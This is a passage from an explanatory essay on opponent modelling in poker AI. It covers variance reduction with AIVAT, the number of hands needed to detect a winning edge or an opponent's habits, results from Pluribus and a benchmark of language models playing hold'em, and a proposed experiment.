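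Ge and colleagues designed both games to make self-play fail. In one, the opponents' strategy lies almost on the boundary between two equilibria, and the other has a ruinous penalty. Neither game is poker, where self-play produced a program that beat professionals. The learner also had direct access to the opponents' true strategy. The experiments therefore show that a player who knows how the actual opponents play should respond to them, but they don't show how hard it is to get that knowledge.

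A player that learned the right reply could still be exploited. In the majority game, every method ended with a strategy that loses 1 per round if the opponents switch to the other number. Ge and colleagues found that opponents could also easily exploit all the learned strategies in the 30-player game.

### How many hands it takes to see a profit

Because of luck, it takes a very long time to tell whether relying on a model is making a player money. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report that Pluribus lost 0.070 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals, with a standard error of 0.088, before any correction for luck. The reported win of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, comes from AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck.

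AIVAT compares the actual outcome with the average outcome across other possible cards and other choices by any player whose strategy is known. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) proves that this does not bias the result and reports that it can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

A standard error of 0.088 over 10,000 hands means that a single hand typically varies by 0.088 × √10,000 = 8.8 big blinds. With AIVAT the figure is 2.5. For an edge of e big blinds per hand to stand out from zero by two standard errors, a player with a typical variation of s needs about

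(2s/e)² hands.

| Edge per 100 hands, in big blinds | Hands needed without AIVAT | Hands needed with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 124,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.1 million | 250,000 |

Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals usually play. At about 40 seconds per hand, or 90 hands an hour, a professional would need nearly 1,400 hours to play 124,000 hands.

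Even two-player matches have had the same difficulty. Schmid describes one in which the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 0.09 big blinds per hand, yet after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Better corrections exist, but they need information that a player at a real table does not have. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests poker agents built on language models, reports that a version of AIVAT using the opponent's known equilibrium strategy reduces variance about thirtyfold, so that 5,000 hands count for as much as 150,000.

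A correction such as AIVAT can also mislead a player who adjusts it after seeing the results. AIVAT needs an estimate of how good each situation is, and Kim and Sandholm show that choosing these estimates to suit the data can produce almost any answer. In one demonstration, they made all 14 participants in the Pluribus match appear to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Kim and Sandholm recommend fixing the estimates before looking at the hands.

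### How many hands a useful model needs

A model of an opponent can become useful long before it can be confirmed from the player's winnings, because the opponent's habits are easier to measure than the player's profit. Suppose a player makes a pot-sized bluff on the last betting round. The bluff makes money if the opponent folds more than half the time. If the opponent actually folds 60% of the time, the player needs about 100 observations before the difference from 50% reaches two standard errors. If the opponent folds 70% of the time, 25 are enough.

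If the opponent faces such a bet once every 50 hands, the player needs about 5,000 hands (roughly 56 hours at the table) to detect the smaller habit and about 1,250 hands (roughly 14 hours) to detect the larger one. With a pot of six big blinds and a 60% chance of a fold, each bluff gains 1.2 big blinds on average. A player who can bluff this way once every 100 hands then earns an extra 1.2 big blinds per 100 hands, but would need more than two million hands to see that profit in uncorrected results.

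How often an opponent folds is the easiest habit to measure, because everyone sees each fold. How often they bluff takes longer to learn, because a player sees the bettor's cards only when somebody calls. At a six-player table, there are also fewer hands to learn from in each situation, because an opponent may play differently in each seat and against different numbers of players.

A few thousand hands against the same opponent can justify a handful of corrections to a sensible starting strategy. The professionals in the Pluribus match played an average of about 3,800 hands each, which would have been enough to find some large and common mistakes but few subtle ones.

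Learning an opponent's whole strategy from scratch is much harder. Nguyen and colleagues ran tests in two-player Leduc poker, measuring loss on a scale where assuming random play scores 1. When the opponent used a strategy from the player's library, a Bayesian method brought the loss below 0.07 after five hands. Against opponents whose play the library could represent, the two best methods that did not use the library needed 4,680 or 46,800 hands to reach the same level. The larger number is 100 hands for each of the opponent's information sets. Three-player limit hold'em has about 500 quadrillion information sets, so no player could collect that many hands for each one.

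Modelling in hold'em therefore depends on opponents resembling types that the player already knows. Unlike in the equal-share theorem, the opponents at a table may play quite differently from one another, as long as each plays like many other people whose hands the player has studied.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models at two-player no-limit hold'em under conditions unusually favourable to adaptation. They played in blocks of 100 hands, and each model could read the full history of the block, including both players' cards even after a fold. The models were told to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit the opponent. Each pair played 20,000 hands, with every deal played twice so that both models held the same cards.

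GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Grok 4 came third with 27.1, although it beat only three of its nine opponents. Its winnings came from a few lopsided pairings, so its rank depended heavily on who else was playing. The ranking reflects both adaptation and general skill, so it does not show how much the models gained from reading the history. Blocks of 100 hands are also short, since a situation that comes up once every 50 hands would occur only twice.

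### What would settle the matter

Researchers could use records from online card rooms to measure how far individual players differ from the room's average and whether a player's habits in one month predict that player's habits in the next. There is little to model beyond the average unless these differences mostly persist, in which case a player could use old records as a starting point and would need fewer new hands to model an opponent.

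An experiment could then test whether modelling opponents increases winnings. Researchers would compare one six-player program's results when it never adapts, when it adjusts only to the average opponent, and when it also models each individual. The program should play both in a large pool with new opponents every hand and at tables where the same five opponents stay. Some of those opponents should also model the program. Folded cards should stay hidden, and the researchers should choose any correction for luck in advance.

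At the precision of the Pluribus match, detecting a difference of one big blind per 100 hands between two versions would take about 500,000 hands per version with AIVAT, or 6.2 million without it. Programs can play that many. The most informative result would be how soon individual models earn more than the correction for the average opponent. Modelling is practical for people who regularly play together if this takes a few thousand hands. If it takes hundreds of thousands, most opponents will have left the table or changed their habits before the models become useful.
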